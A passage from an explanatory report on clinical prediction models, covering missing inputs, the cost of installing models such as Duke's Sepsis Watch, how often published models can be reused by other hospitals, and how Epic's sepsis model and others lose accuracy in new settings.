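| 55, as in Kotula's network without the notes | 58% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

A model with 100 predictors would need each input to be sound about 99.93% of the time for all of them to be sound together 93% of the time, as in a seven-predictor model. Each input could then fail only 7 times in 10,000, rather than 1 in 100.

Real failures are not independent. If the connection to the laboratory breaks, 40 blood results may vanish together while the other 60 inputs arrive normally. With this clustering, more than 37% of predictions have every input intact, but the rest are missing more inputs each. A mapping error, such as a wrong unit, instead affects every patient until someone corrects it. If engineers have a 1% chance of getting each of 100 mappings wrong, the installed model has a 63% chance of containing at least one such error.

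Developers of complex models can fairly reply that a prediction doesn't need every input. A gradient-boosted model can learn which branch of a tree to follow when a value is missing. When a model has 100 predictors, many also carry overlapping information, so losing one may barely change the estimated risk, whereas a seven-item score loses a large part of its information without the breathing rate. Duke's researchers designed their sepsis model with an extra statistical layer that estimated the course of each measurement between readings. They left this layer out of the first live version because it was laborious to install, and performance hardly fell.

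This tolerance of missing values has limits. Stanford's 12 models performed better when more predictors were available. It also doesn't help with wrong values, such as a temperature in the wrong unit, because they don't appear as missing.

The greater danger is that the program gives no warning when inputs are missing. A risk of 18% calculated from 40 inputs looks the same on the screen as one calculated from 100. By contrast, *Implementation of a Laboratory-Integrated Clinical Decision Support System for CKD Screening* describes a rule-based system for kidney disease that issued no classification for 319 of 10,733 requests (3.0%) because samples or results were missing. The patients' doctors could see that there was no classification and repeat the test.

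However, both simple and complex models can be designed to fail visibly. *Interpretable machine learning models for predicting perioperative myocardial injury in non-cardiac surgery* presents a readable model whose planned installation would automatically fill in missing values or work around them. By contrast, Corbin and colleagues suggest that a complex model withhold its prediction when more than a set number of inputs are missing. The PREDICT team's software checks each night how often each predictor is missing or out of range. Such checks reduce the danger, but someone has to read the reports and investigate, which is more work with 100 predictors than with seven.

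### What installations have cost

Sepsis Watch took about two and a half years and 8,000 staff hours to build and launch. Clinicians at Duke proposed it in October 2015, work began in April 2016, and the system went live in the emergency department on 5 November 2018. Those hours equal roughly four years of full-time work for one person, not counting the many students and trainee doctors who took part. The model is a recurrent neural network that updates each patient's risk every hour. Separate rules check every five minutes for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis.

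The team spent much of its effort deciding who would receive the warnings and what the recipients would do. An earlier alert system at Duke had worn staff out without improving outcomes. The team therefore sent the new warnings to the hospital's rapid response nurses, who review the patient's data and phone the emergency doctor. These nurses and doctors had rarely worked together. In the four weeks before launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between them, while the statisticians and software developers had little contact with frontline staff.

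The team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. On an average day about 7 patients were at high risk and another 14 already met the criteria. A committee of nurses, doctors and managers followed the results each week and approved changes. In one early change, the rapid response nurse began phoning the patient's own nurse, because messages through the nurse in charge of intake were not reaching the right person quickly enough.

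Duke had installed a regression model to find patients with chronic kidney disease who should see a specialist. In *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data*, Sendak, Balu and Schulman (2017) put the cost of validating the model and fitting it into clinical work at $217,138. They estimated that repeating this work in every US multihospital system would cost $38.8 million. Because the model was a regression, the expense can't have come from a calculation that was hard to interpret.

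Sepsis Watch evidently cost more than the kidney project, since 8,000 hours of staff time would exceed the kidney project's entire cost at any rate above about $27 an hour. But the difference is a poor estimate of how much a complex model adds to the cost, because the sepsis team built a new model, a new application and live data connections that later projects could reuse. They also needed answers within minutes, while a referral to a kidney specialist can wait.

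Computing power can be cheap. Stanford's cloud bill for running 12 models over five weeks was less than $300. The hospital also needed data scientists, engineers, EHR specialists and network security staff, who would have cost far more.

Each additional model can take less work if the models share the same data preparation. Before building individual models, the Toronto hospital put its records into a common set of 18 tables, which refresh daily and also serve research and administration. Yan and colleagues give no staff hours or costs, but they consider the main disadvantage of the approach to be the time and resources needed to create the tables. If a hospital wants only one model, the tables may never save as much work as they took to build.

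Yan and colleagues also show how much the workload depends on the alert threshold. In a hypothetical project, 205 of 930 cases over ten months have the outcome. One threshold produces 494 alerts, about 49 a month, and identifies 154 of the 205. A stricter one produces 72 alerts, about 7 a month, and identifies only 39. If each alert leads to a palliative care consultation and the hospital has few palliative care specialists, the stricter threshold may be the only workable one. Where a warning can wait, the PREDICT team prefers to email one person who coordinates the response. In one project, pharmacists learn which children with cancer are likely to vomit so they can improve the children's preventive medication.

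Other hospitals have had similar difficulties. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* (Lee, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 44 studies of models that hospitals or clinics had put into use. Of these, 14 mentioned alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding because there are too many alerts, and 11 of those used alerts that interrupted people. Other studies described too little training, extra work for the care team and trouble finding the right EHR fields.

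Most of these obstacles probably have little to do with complexity. Of the 30 models that the hospitals had built or adapted themselves, 17 were regressions and only 3 used machine learning, with the method unstated for the rest. Lee and colleagues did not compare obstacles by type of model, so their review can't show whether complex models had more trouble. In one case, simplicity worked against installation, because clinicians thought they could easily memorise the guidelines and saw no need for software that calculated a score for appendicitis in children.

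### What a simple model saves

A simple model reduces engineering work mainly because it uses fewer predictors. If it has seven instead of 100, engineers have 93 fewer fields to find, map and monitor. Nurses can even add up a score such as NEWS2 by hand, with no connection to the EHR, but this takes nursing time at every round of observations.

A readable calculation also saves some work, though less. An engineer can calculate the right answer for a few patients by hand and compare it with the program's output, which makes a mapping error easier to find. The hospital may also be able to program a short equation directly into its EHR instead of maintaining an outside service.

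Little of this reduces the work on the ward. If Duke had used a points score for sepsis, it would still have needed nurses to read the warnings, doctors to take the nurses' calls, training, a committee and a legal review. The work could increase if the simple model ranked patients less well. In the earlier example of 1,000 ward patients, a simpler model that had to flag 350 patients instead of 300 to find the same 80 would add 50 unnecessary visits, and such visits would recur for as long as the hospital used the model.

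New software may also shrink the advantage of having few predictors. FHIR-Former uses a language model that takes FHIR records as input, which should reduce the work of preparing each predictor separately, at least in hospitals that have already converted their records to FHIR. Coding agents could plausibly write much of the remaining software, such as database queries, unit conversions and range checks, but someone would still have to ask the nurses what an ambiguous entry means. Faster programming would not shorten a silent run much, because the hospital must still wait for patients' outcomes.

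## Can other hospitals obtain the model at all?

A hospital needs a copy of the model to map its predictors and test it silently. Stanford and Duke built their own models, so they had every file. Another hospital usually starts with the published paper and whatever the researchers put online with it. The type of model largely determines whether that is enough to calculate the same risk for the same patient.

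### What a second hospital needs

| Type of model | What the hospital needs | What papers often give instead |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | The points table and, for a probability, a table converting totals into risks | Points with no conversion to a risk |
| Regression | Every coefficient, the constant, and the units and coding of each predictor | Odds ratios or a nomogram |
| Gradient boosting or neural network | The trained model file, the code that prepares the data and runs the model, and the software versions | A ranking of important predictors, a SHAP plot or the training code |

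Any hospital with the NEWS2 chart can work out that the 71-year-old woman with pneumonia scores 6. To use a regression, a hospital needs the coefficients and the constant, also called the intercept. In the invented example, s was −9 + 0.15 × breathing rate + 0.02 × pulse. Without the −9, the hospital would get 5.38 for this woman, which it could not convert into a risk. It could get a working model by estimating the constant from its own past patients, but it could then no longer test whether the original model predicted the right average risk, because it would have set that average itself.

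Many medical papers print odds ratios instead of coefficients. An odds ratio is e raised to the power of the coefficient, so a reader can recover the coefficient by taking the natural logarithm, but only approximately, because the printed ratio is rounded. The pulse coefficient of 0.02 becomes an odds ratio of 1.02 per beat, and a printed 1.02 could stand for any value from 1.015 to 1.025. Even if the reader knew the rest of the equation exactly, the woman's calculated risk could be anywhere from 1.5% to 4.2%, whereas the original coefficient gives 2.6%.

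A nomogram is a regression drawn as a chart. The doctor finds the patient's value on each predictor's scale, reads off the points, adds them up and finds the risk on a final scale. This works for one patient at a time, but a researcher who wants to test the model on 5,000 patients would have to read the chart 5,000 times or reconstruct the equation by measuring the picture. Publishing the equation as well solves this problem. *Baseline 25-hydroxyvitamin D and progression-free survival*, a paper on prostate cancer, has a nomogram in the text and the complete coefficients in a supplement. The supplement also gives the baseline survival, which a time-to-event model uses in place of a constant, and instructions for calculating a patient's probability.

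Nobody can print a boosted model or neural network in this way. A hospital needs the trained file, which holds every question and leaf value in hundreds of trees, or every weight in the network. It also needs the code that prepares the data. If the developers rescaled pulse so that the average patient had a value of 0, a hospital that entered a raw pulse of 104 would get a meaningless risk and probably no error message.

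A list of important predictors cannot replace the model file. It might show that breathing rate matters most, but not how much the risk rises between 22 and 30 breaths a minute. Training code, the program that built the model, is not enough either. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* that recreating the model also requires the original patients' data and the training settings, and that similar data may not produce a model that performs as well.

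Every type of model needs exact definitions of its predictors. The developers of eCARTv5 treated lactate results more than 24 hours old as missing, so a hospital that entered those older results would be giving the model different inputs under the same name. According to *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, a review of models for tears in the body's main artery, only 37.5% of studies defined their predictors and 27.5% gave full details of the model.

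### How often papers supply it

The most direct comparison between types of model comes from radiology. Lee's team examined 268 papers that developed a model and appeared in five leading radiology journals in 2022. Two radiologists judged that an outsider could run 107 of the models (39.9%) on new patients. These included 88 of the 120 regressions (73.3%) and 13 of the 113 deep-learning models (11.5%), which use neural networks with many layers. They also included 6 of the 35 models that used other methods (17.1%).

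The comparison favors regression more than it appears to, because the radiologists counted a regression as available even if the paper gave only a nomogram or odds ratios, but generally required both the weights and the code to run them for a deep-learning model. They did not check whether any of the code worked.

A readable equation can also depend on software that the second hospital lacks. Many of the papers used radiomics, in which a program turns an outlined region of a scan, such as a tumour, into numerical measurements that serve as predictors. Of the 106 papers that used radiomics packages, 47 (44.3%) had an available model. This group overlaps with the others because a model that uses radiomics measurements can be a regression. When Lee and colleagues counted only models whose data preparation relied on open-source software, the number available fell from 94 to 52 among the 155 models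 that did not use deep learning, but only from 13 to 11 among the deep-learning models. Much of the first drop was due to the software used to outline the region. If any outlining program would do, 74 of the 94 models would remain available.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of cognitive impairment in patients with hypertension*, applied a stricter test to a much smaller field. They asked whether a third party could calculate an individual patient's probability without contacting the authors. Of 17 studies, four passed, eight allowed only approximate use and five gave too little information. All three studies that proposed a boosted model were in the last group because none supplied code or a model file. But only four of the 14 regression studies passed. Most of the others lacked a clearly reported constant, and one gave a points score but no way to convert the total into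 a probability. The radiologists' definition would have counted most of these 14 as available.

Two of the three boosted-model papers contain a nomogram. A nomogram gives each predictor its own scale, so it generally cannot represent a boosted model, in which the effect of one predictor may depend on the values of others. The charts presumably show a simpler regression fitted to the same data. A hospital that used one of these charts would be using a different model from the one that produced the paper's main results.

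Cancer research has a similar shortage. Of 46 papers from December 2022 that used machine learning to predict the course of a cancer, 11 (24%) gave enough information for someone else to use the model. Twelve had a statement about sharing code, and two of those offered the code only on request.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory analysis of predictive models in the field of myelitis*, rated 11 models for inflammation of the spinal cord. They considered one model, a points score, ready for immediate use. They judged that four others could be used by anyone willing to extract the rules from the paper by hand, and that the remaining six were unusable. Their categories are rough, since they put another model with fully published scoring rules in the middle group and rated one unusable because someone has to assess the MRI scan manually, which is extra work for staff rather than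 a failure to publish.

Larger reviews have counted shared code, which is easier to detect than a usable model. Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026), in *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, covered 3,967 papers that cited TRIPOD, a reporting checklist for prediction models, or its 2024 successor, TRIPOD+AI. They used a language model to read the papers and checked its answers against human readers on a sample of 500. Only 12.2% of the papers shared code. The share may be lower across all prediction research, since the papers in this review came from researchers who knew of the checklist. But the figure does not measure how many models are usable, because other hospitals can use a regression model without code if the paper prints its full equation.

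Shared code is often hard to run. Of the 380 code repositories that Sounack and colleagues could open, 37.6% listed the other software the code needed and only 21.6% specified the versions. Some contained file paths that existed only on the authors' computers. Another 38 links didn't lead to usable code, typically because the repository was private or the address was wrong. In an earlier attempt to rerun thousands of notebooks (files that combine code with its results) from biomedical papers, only 5.3% ran from start to finish.

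*Using machine learning methods to predict all-cause somatic hospitalizations in adults* (Askar, Tafavvoghi and colleagues, 2024) covers 116 studies, of which 17 (15%) had made their code available and six had put their model into practice. These counts do not show that withholding code prevents use, since a hospital can install its own model without publishing anything. Withholding code does affect other hospitals that might have tested or adopted the model, and models published in usable form seem more likely to be externally validated.

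### Why developers withhold models

Some omissions are probably oversights, since researchers gain nothing by hiding a regression's constant and could print it in one line. Developers of complex models also have reasons to withhold information deliberately.

The most obvious reason to withhold a model is money. A company that publishes its trained model gives competitors the product, and a university may hope to license its own. Carter, Attia and colleagues of the Mayo Clinic also raise questions about the ownership and financial value of large medical datasets in *Pragmatic considerations for fostering reproducible research in artificial intelligence* (2019). A hospital that has spent years assembling such data may see the trained model as part of the return on that work.

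Sharing a model may also compromise patient privacy. A model with many fitted weights may retain traces of individual patients, and Lee and colleagues mention the theoretical possibility that an attacker could use it to re-identify someone. A support vector machine even stores some past patients' values in its file, because it classifies new patients by comparing them with those past ones. Short models have an advantage here, since a printed equation with seven coefficients reveals almost nothing about any one person. However, developers of large models can cite privacy as a reason not to share them when their main concern is commercial.

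Medical-device rules can also discourage sharing. Software intended to guide a patient's care may count as a medical device in the European Union and the United States, so researchers who distribute a working model may take on legal duties they cannot meet. One team in the radiology review offered its trained networks on request, but when Lee and colleagues asked for them, they learned they would have to sign an agreement that limited use and required compliance with EU regulations. Publishing a simple model as a web calculator can raise the same issue, but printing it as a table in a journal article is much less likely to.

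Even researchers who are willing to share a model may stop maintaining it. Someone has to document the code, answer questions and fix it when other software changes, and this work brings less academic credit than a new paper. How much each reason contributes is unclear. Lee and colleagues inferred the commercial, privacy and legal reasons without surveying researchers who had withheld their models.

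### The case for proprietary models

A hospital can use a model without seeing its calculation. In the federal survey, most US hospitals with predictive models had some from their EHR vendor. These hospitals got them by signing a contract or switching on a feature, which is far easier than rebuilding a model from a paper. The vendor can also spread the cost of installation, regulatory approval, staff support and updates over many customers. A small hospital may be better off with a secret model that the vendor supports than with a free one that nobody maintains any more.

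This is a strong argument about supply, but it doesn't settle whether the model is any good. The hospital depends on the owner for evidence, which outside tests of proprietary models have sometimes contradicted. *Availability of Evidence for Predictive Machine Learning Algorithms in Primary Care*, a review of algorithms already in use, found less public evidence for those that appeared only in US or European device registers than for those described in peer-reviewed papers. Some difference was inevitable, since any algorithm found through a paper has at least that paper as public evidence. Still, regulatory approval does not guarantee that a buyer can read the evidence.

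Owners can let others test a model without giving it away. One company published a web page where readers could try its system that measures COVID-19 damage on lung scans. A demonstration that accepts one scan at a time is too slow for a proper validation, but an owner could let researchers submit thousands of cases, or install a locked copy inside the hospital so that patient data never leave. *Charting a new course in healthcare* proposes a public register that would describe a model's training data, specifications and display to users without including its code. A hospital could use the register to help judge whether a model suits its patients, but could not use it to calculate a patient's risk.

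### Do reporting rules and shared libraries help?

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) asks authors to provide the full model in a form that allows predictions for new patients. This can be a formula, code, a saved file or an application programming interface, which lets another program submit the predictors and receive the risk. Other checklist items cover the definition of each predictor, any rescaling, and what to do when an input is missing or of poor quality. Authors must also state any restrictions on access, such as that the model is proprietary, so an author who states a restriction and withholds the calculation has arguably still followed the checklist.

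In 2025, 29.7% of papers citing only the new checklist, TRIPOD+AI, shared code, against 11.8% of those citing only the older TRIPOD, which had no item on code. The checklist itself may explain little of the difference, because authors who choose guidance on AI may be more used to publishing code or may submit to journals that expect it. The four journals with the highest rates of code sharing in Sounack and colleagues' review, led by *Nature Communications* at 71.4%, all give guidance on it. But journals where more papers shared code did not necessarily have better-organised code.

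*Radiology* was the only one of the five journals in Lee and colleagues' study to require code, and 14 of its 21 deep-learning papers (66.7%) supplied some. But only two (9.5%) supplied a usable model, about the same share as in the other journals. None of the five journals required the trained model. Requiring it would probably lead more papers to supply one, although Lee and colleagues warn that some developers might respond by avoiding peer-reviewed journals altogether.

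A further checklist, TRIPOD-Code, is under development. Pollard, Sounack and colleagues' *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories* (2026) focuses mainly on the code used to clean the data and to build and evaluate the model. It treats the sharing of trained models as a separate matter, so better compliance with TRIPOD-Code could still leave a second hospital without the trained model.

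Libraries of models address that gap more directly. *A Prediction Model Library* (Williams, Reps and Rijnbeek, 2021) proposed a central collection where researchers could find models, test them on their own patients and upload the results. The resulting DELPHI library accepts models that run on data in the OMOP common data model, a standard layout for patient records. If two hospitals have both converted their records to this layout, one can run the other's model with much less new code for preparing the data. Researchers are using the shared framework, and *Clinical Models* (Reps and Rijnbeek, 2026) lists published models built with the same network's software, on subjects from stroke to opioid use disorder.

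Converting records to a common layout is a large job, and hospitals usually convert a research copy rather than the live record. The format is therefore likely to help more with external validation than with use on a ward. BISS Institute's *FAIR4AI* describes two related projects still in progress: a searchable catalogue of healthcare models, and a tool that would fetch a model from the catalogue, test it locally and report the results back. It is not yet clear whether any of these libraries leads more hospitals to adopt a model.

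Web calculators are a simpler remedy and can run any kind of calculation behind a form. One regression in Sun and colleagues' review had an online calculator but no clearly reported constant, so a doctor could use it for a patient but a researcher could not reconstruct it exactly. A doctor can reasonably type seven values into a form, but not the 97 that eCARTv5 uses, especially every time a new observation arrives. If the researchers stop paying for the website, doctors lose the model unless the paper contains the equation.

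## Does a model keep working in another hospital or a later year?

A hospital that has a working copy of a model still has to check whether the model works on its own patients. Most models do worse on new patients than on the ones their developers used. Part of the drop comes from overfitting, where the model has learned chance patterns in its development data. The rest comes from dataset shift, which can reduce the performance of even a model with no overfitting.

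### What changes from one hospital to the next

The simplest change is in how often the outcome occurs. Suppose researchers build a model on 1,000 ward patients, of whom 100 deteriorate, and it sorts them into three groups with risks of 2%, 10% and 30%. A second hospital has, in each group, the same number of patients who stay well but half as many who deteriorate.

| Predicted risk | Deteriorated, first hospital | Deteriorated, second hospital | Actual risk, second hospital |
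|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 of 500 | 5 of 495 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 30 of 300 | 15 of 285 | 5.3% |
| 30% | 60 of 200 | 30 of 170 | 17.6% |
| All patients | 100 of 1,000 | 50 of 950 | 5.3% |

The AUROC is 0.79 in both hospitals because the patients who deteriorate are spread across the three groups in the same way in each hospital, and so are the patients who don't. But the model predicts 89 deteriorations in the second hospital, where only 50 occur. If doctors there visit every patient with a predicted risk of at least 10%, they will visit everyone in the middle group, whose real risk is about 5%. The net benefit falls from 0.044 per patient in the first hospital to just below zero in the second, which would do slightly better without the model. Subtracting 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, from the model's constant halves every patient's predicted odds and corrects the predicted risks in all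 three groups. Doctors would then visit only the top group, for a net benefit of 0.015 per patient.

The AUROC changes when the patients become more or less alike. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently in a Boston health system with nine hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.89 across everyone who came, about two-thirds of whom went home from the emergency department, and 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The model and the months were the same, but the admitted group excluded most people with minor problems such as a sprained ankle, who are easy to rank below patients with sepsis. The AUROC of a points score can vary in the same way. Xing, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Recalibration, and Implementation of In-Hospital Mortality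 Prediction Models for Myocardial Infarction*, report that GRACE, a score for patients with heart attacks and related conditions, had an AUROC of 0.93 in one Chinese group and 0.75 in heart attack patients with end-stage kidney disease.

Hospitals also differ in how they test patients and record the results, and these practices change over time. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues collected examples in *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*. When US hospitals adopted a new set of diagnosis codes, the apparent frequency of one in six disease categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20%. A model that predicted death in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital replaced its data software, because the new program stored the same measurements differently. Newer tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, detect it in many patients who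 have not had a heart attack, so a positive result is weaker evidence of a heart attack than it was when researchers built the older models.

Some predictors, like the lactate tests in Sepsis Watch, reflect the doctor's judgment more than the patient's condition. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, when staff ordered the test was more informative than the result. If a hospital later adds such a test to a standard bundle for every new admission, the model will treat all of those patients as if a doctor had been worried about them.

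When treatment improves, a model built on older data predicts risks that are too high. In England, the calibration of a cardiovascular model worsened over the years, and the main reason seems to be that more people took statins.

Finally, a model in use can alter the outcomes it predicts. Besides creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, a warning can lead nurses to prevent the predicted deterioration. If the hospital then refits the model on the records of patients saved this way, the new version will underestimate the risk of similar patients. Alerts can also affect which patients are recorded as having the outcome. Under Sepsis-3, the definition most researchers use, an infection counts as suspected only if clinicians order both a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore turn a doubtful case into a confirmed one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) acknowledge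 this about their own results in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's first sepsis model, released in 2018 and installed by hundreds of US hospitals, is the best-known example of a clinical prediction model failing in a new setting. It was a penalised logistic regression, which keeps coefficients small to limit overfitting, but it was proprietary and no doctor could read it.

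Epic's information sheet for its sepsis model gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported an AUROC of 0.63 on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight of them to find one case.

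Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated onset from when a clinician intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the model predicted sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

A later Michigan study shows how little that helps. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020. The first version had an AUROC of 0.87 when the study included every prediction up to discharge, and 0.62 when it included only those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. When the study also excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a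 lactate test, the AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such a sign came before the patient met the criteria. Earlier predictions are also based on less data, so the model's use of signs that doctors suspected sepsis may not explain the whole drop, but either cause makes the model less useful to a nurse deciding which patient to worry about next.

Meanwhile COVID-19 had changed who was in hospital. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted 953 alerts a day three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and 1,363 a day three weeks after, although the number of inpatients had fallen by 35%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct, but the study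 did not measure accuracy. Michigan's nurses still found the alerts too frequent, and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022, which found that the first version of Epic's model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish in sicker patients and that the model might be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases, although those hospitals also have the least sepsis to detect.

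These results no longer describe the model in use at hospitals that have upgraded to the second version, which Epic released in 2022. This version uses gradient boosting with 66 predictors, its developers trained it on Sepsis-3 cases, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the first version.

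The largest evaluation so far, by Wong, Currey and colleagues, covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems between 2023 and 2025. The second version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. The AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, so the model's performance did not merely reflect what doctors had already ordered.

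Scores from the second version still aren't comparable between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to alert at a score of 14 and Emory, in Atlanta, at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could easily miss most of its cases or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. With each hospital's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis ranged from 13% at Michigan to 26% at Oregon. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, which excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

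Two further evaluations came out in 2026. Dutta and colleagues found that performance depended on how sepsis was defined. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. When they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75, a larger drop than any Wong and colleagues found.

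Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the second version in three Boston-area hospitals without local tuning (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). It had an AUROC of 0.86 when judged in the usual way, by each patient's highest score. They then judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, and the average of the AUROCs for each hour of the stay was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, the average fell to 0.53 because early false alarms muted later warnings.

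The 0.62 is not directly comparable with the 0.75 to 0.85 that Wong and colleagues found for single predictions over 12 hours. The lack of tuning may have lowered it, and so may the method of comparing patients only with others at the same point in their stay. The number of false alerts better reflects what a nurse would experience, and it is high in every evaluation. Even in Wong and colleagues' tuned systems, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

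### Do simple models travel better?

There are good reasons to expect simpler models to stay accurate more often in another hospital or a later year. A model with seven predictors has fewer inputs that can shift than one with 66, and fewer coefficients to fit, which leaves less room for overfitting. It is also less likely to depend on something nobody meant to include. Finlayson and colleagues describe a neural network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the model of X-ray scanner and the date of the order. Its accuracy dropped when researchers compared images that matched on these details. A points score can use the scanner model only if its developers assign points to it.

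But simple models also lose performance, sometimes a lot. Gulati, Brazil and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Prediction Models for Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease*, tested 63 published models on participants in four large clinical trials. They calculated each risk from the printed coefficients, so a reader could check these models. The median AUROC fell from 0.77 in development to 0.63. They measured each model's loss as a share of its original AUROC above 0.5, the level of chance, and the median loss was 60%. About half of the loss arose because the trial participants were more alike than the original patients, and the rest because the relationships in the models did not hold.

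The losses were large enough to harm decisions. At an action threshold of half the average risk, using the model had a lower net benefit than treating everybody in 41 of 62 pairings of a model with a trial. At a threshold equal to the average risk, using the model was worse than the better of treating everybody or treating nobody in only five pairings. An imported model may therefore still help doctors sort patients into above and below average risk, but mislead those who want to identify patients at very low or very high risk.

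Published validations show smaller losses. Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, collected 1,147 external validations of cardiovascular models from a registry. The median loss, measured in the same way, was 10.7%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.77. The difference from Gulati's 60% is probably due partly to the narrow range of trial participants and partly to researchers choosing where to test a model and which tests to publish.

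Venema and colleagues also checked how well the developers had built each model, including whether they had enough patients with the outcome for each predictor and how they handled missing data. Models with no faults lost a median of 0.9%, against 11.7% for models with at least one. This comparison rests on few examples, because only 20 of the 556 models had no faults, and they accounted for just 28 of the validations. After adjustment for other factors, each year between development and validation added about 1.2 percentage points to the loss. The number of terms in the model had no statistically significant effect. The registry stops in 2015, so it can't show how modern neural networks or boosted models compare.

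Recent studies that test simple and complex models on the same new patients would be the best evidence, but each has a flaw. In one such comparison, the more complex of the two Epic versions performed better in all four health systems. But Epic also changed the outcome definition and added local tuning when it switched to boosting, and the first version was not really a simple score. The comparison shows that a boosted model can still perform well in new hospitals, but not that boosting caused the improvement.

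*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) compares models across nine services of a single hospital. Fixed sepsis scores lost discrimination in services where their component measurements were less informative, whereas machine-learning models were more stable. Lactate was the only predictor associated with sepsis in all nine services, so a score that gives fixed points to a few measurements will fit some services badly. But the machine-learning models had an advantage because they were developed on this hospital's patients.

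Simplifying a model does not protect its calibration either. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis in adult primary care patients* describes a fuller model and a simplified version, both tested on 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital. The AUROC was 0.84 for the fuller model and 0.80 for the simplified one. Both predicted far too few cases. The actual number was 1.5 times the predicted number for the fuller model and 1.4 times for the simplified one. Both were developed for family doctors, but the test patients were in hospital, and 37% of them had sepsis.

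Some complex models keep working well in other hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke's Sepsis Watch, a neural network, on 205,005 encounters in the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health, and found an AUROC of 0.906 to 0.960. Emergency departments see a wide range of patients, which makes any model look better, but there is no sign here that the network works only at Duke. On present evidence, careful development and a close match between the old and new patients matter more than whether a person can interpret the model.

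### One person, nineteen models

A model can perform well on average in a new place and still give an unreliable estimate for a particular patient. *The BMJ* published a comparison of 19 methods, 12 of them machine learning, for predicting the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, using the records of 3.6 million British patients. Pearson's *Machine learning models about as trustworthy as conventional means for risk prediction* reports that all of them did well enough for the population as a whole. But when a conventional calculator put a patient's risk at 9.5% to 10.5%, a random forest could estimate it at anywhere from 2.9% to 9.2%, and a neural network at 2.4% to 7.2%.

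Part of this disagreement comes from how models handle patients who leave the database before the ten years are up, for example because they move away. A method that ignores this, known as censoring, counts these patients as having stayed healthy and so underestimates everyone's risk. Ordinary logistic regression makes this mistake, as do machine-learning models that ignore censoring. The researchers recommended survival models, which count each patient only for as long as their records last.

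The rest is harder to remove. Two models can get the same share of the AUROC's millions of comparisons right while disagreeing about many individuals. One might give more weight to smoking and the other to blood pressure. Predictions varied among the statistical models too, most of all for patients at higher risk, so choosing an interpretable model does not avoid the problem. These disagreements matter most near a treatment threshold. Gulati and colleagues note that US guidelines recommend statins from a ten-year risk of 7.5%. If that threshold applied, the patient in the example would qualify under the conventional calculator, might or might not under a random forest, and would not under any of the neural networks.

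### Recalibration, refitting and monitoring

A hospital can correct much of the error in predicted risk if it has outcomes for enough of its own patients. The smallest recalibration changes only the constant, as in the example of the two hospitals. A fuller recalibration also multiplies all the coefficients by the same factor. The median factor for the 63 cardiovascular models was 0.62, because their high predictions were too high and their low predictions too low, a typical result of overfitting. In Gulati and colleagues' tests, changing the constant cut the average gap between predicted and observed risk by a median of 57%, and changing both cut it by 97%.

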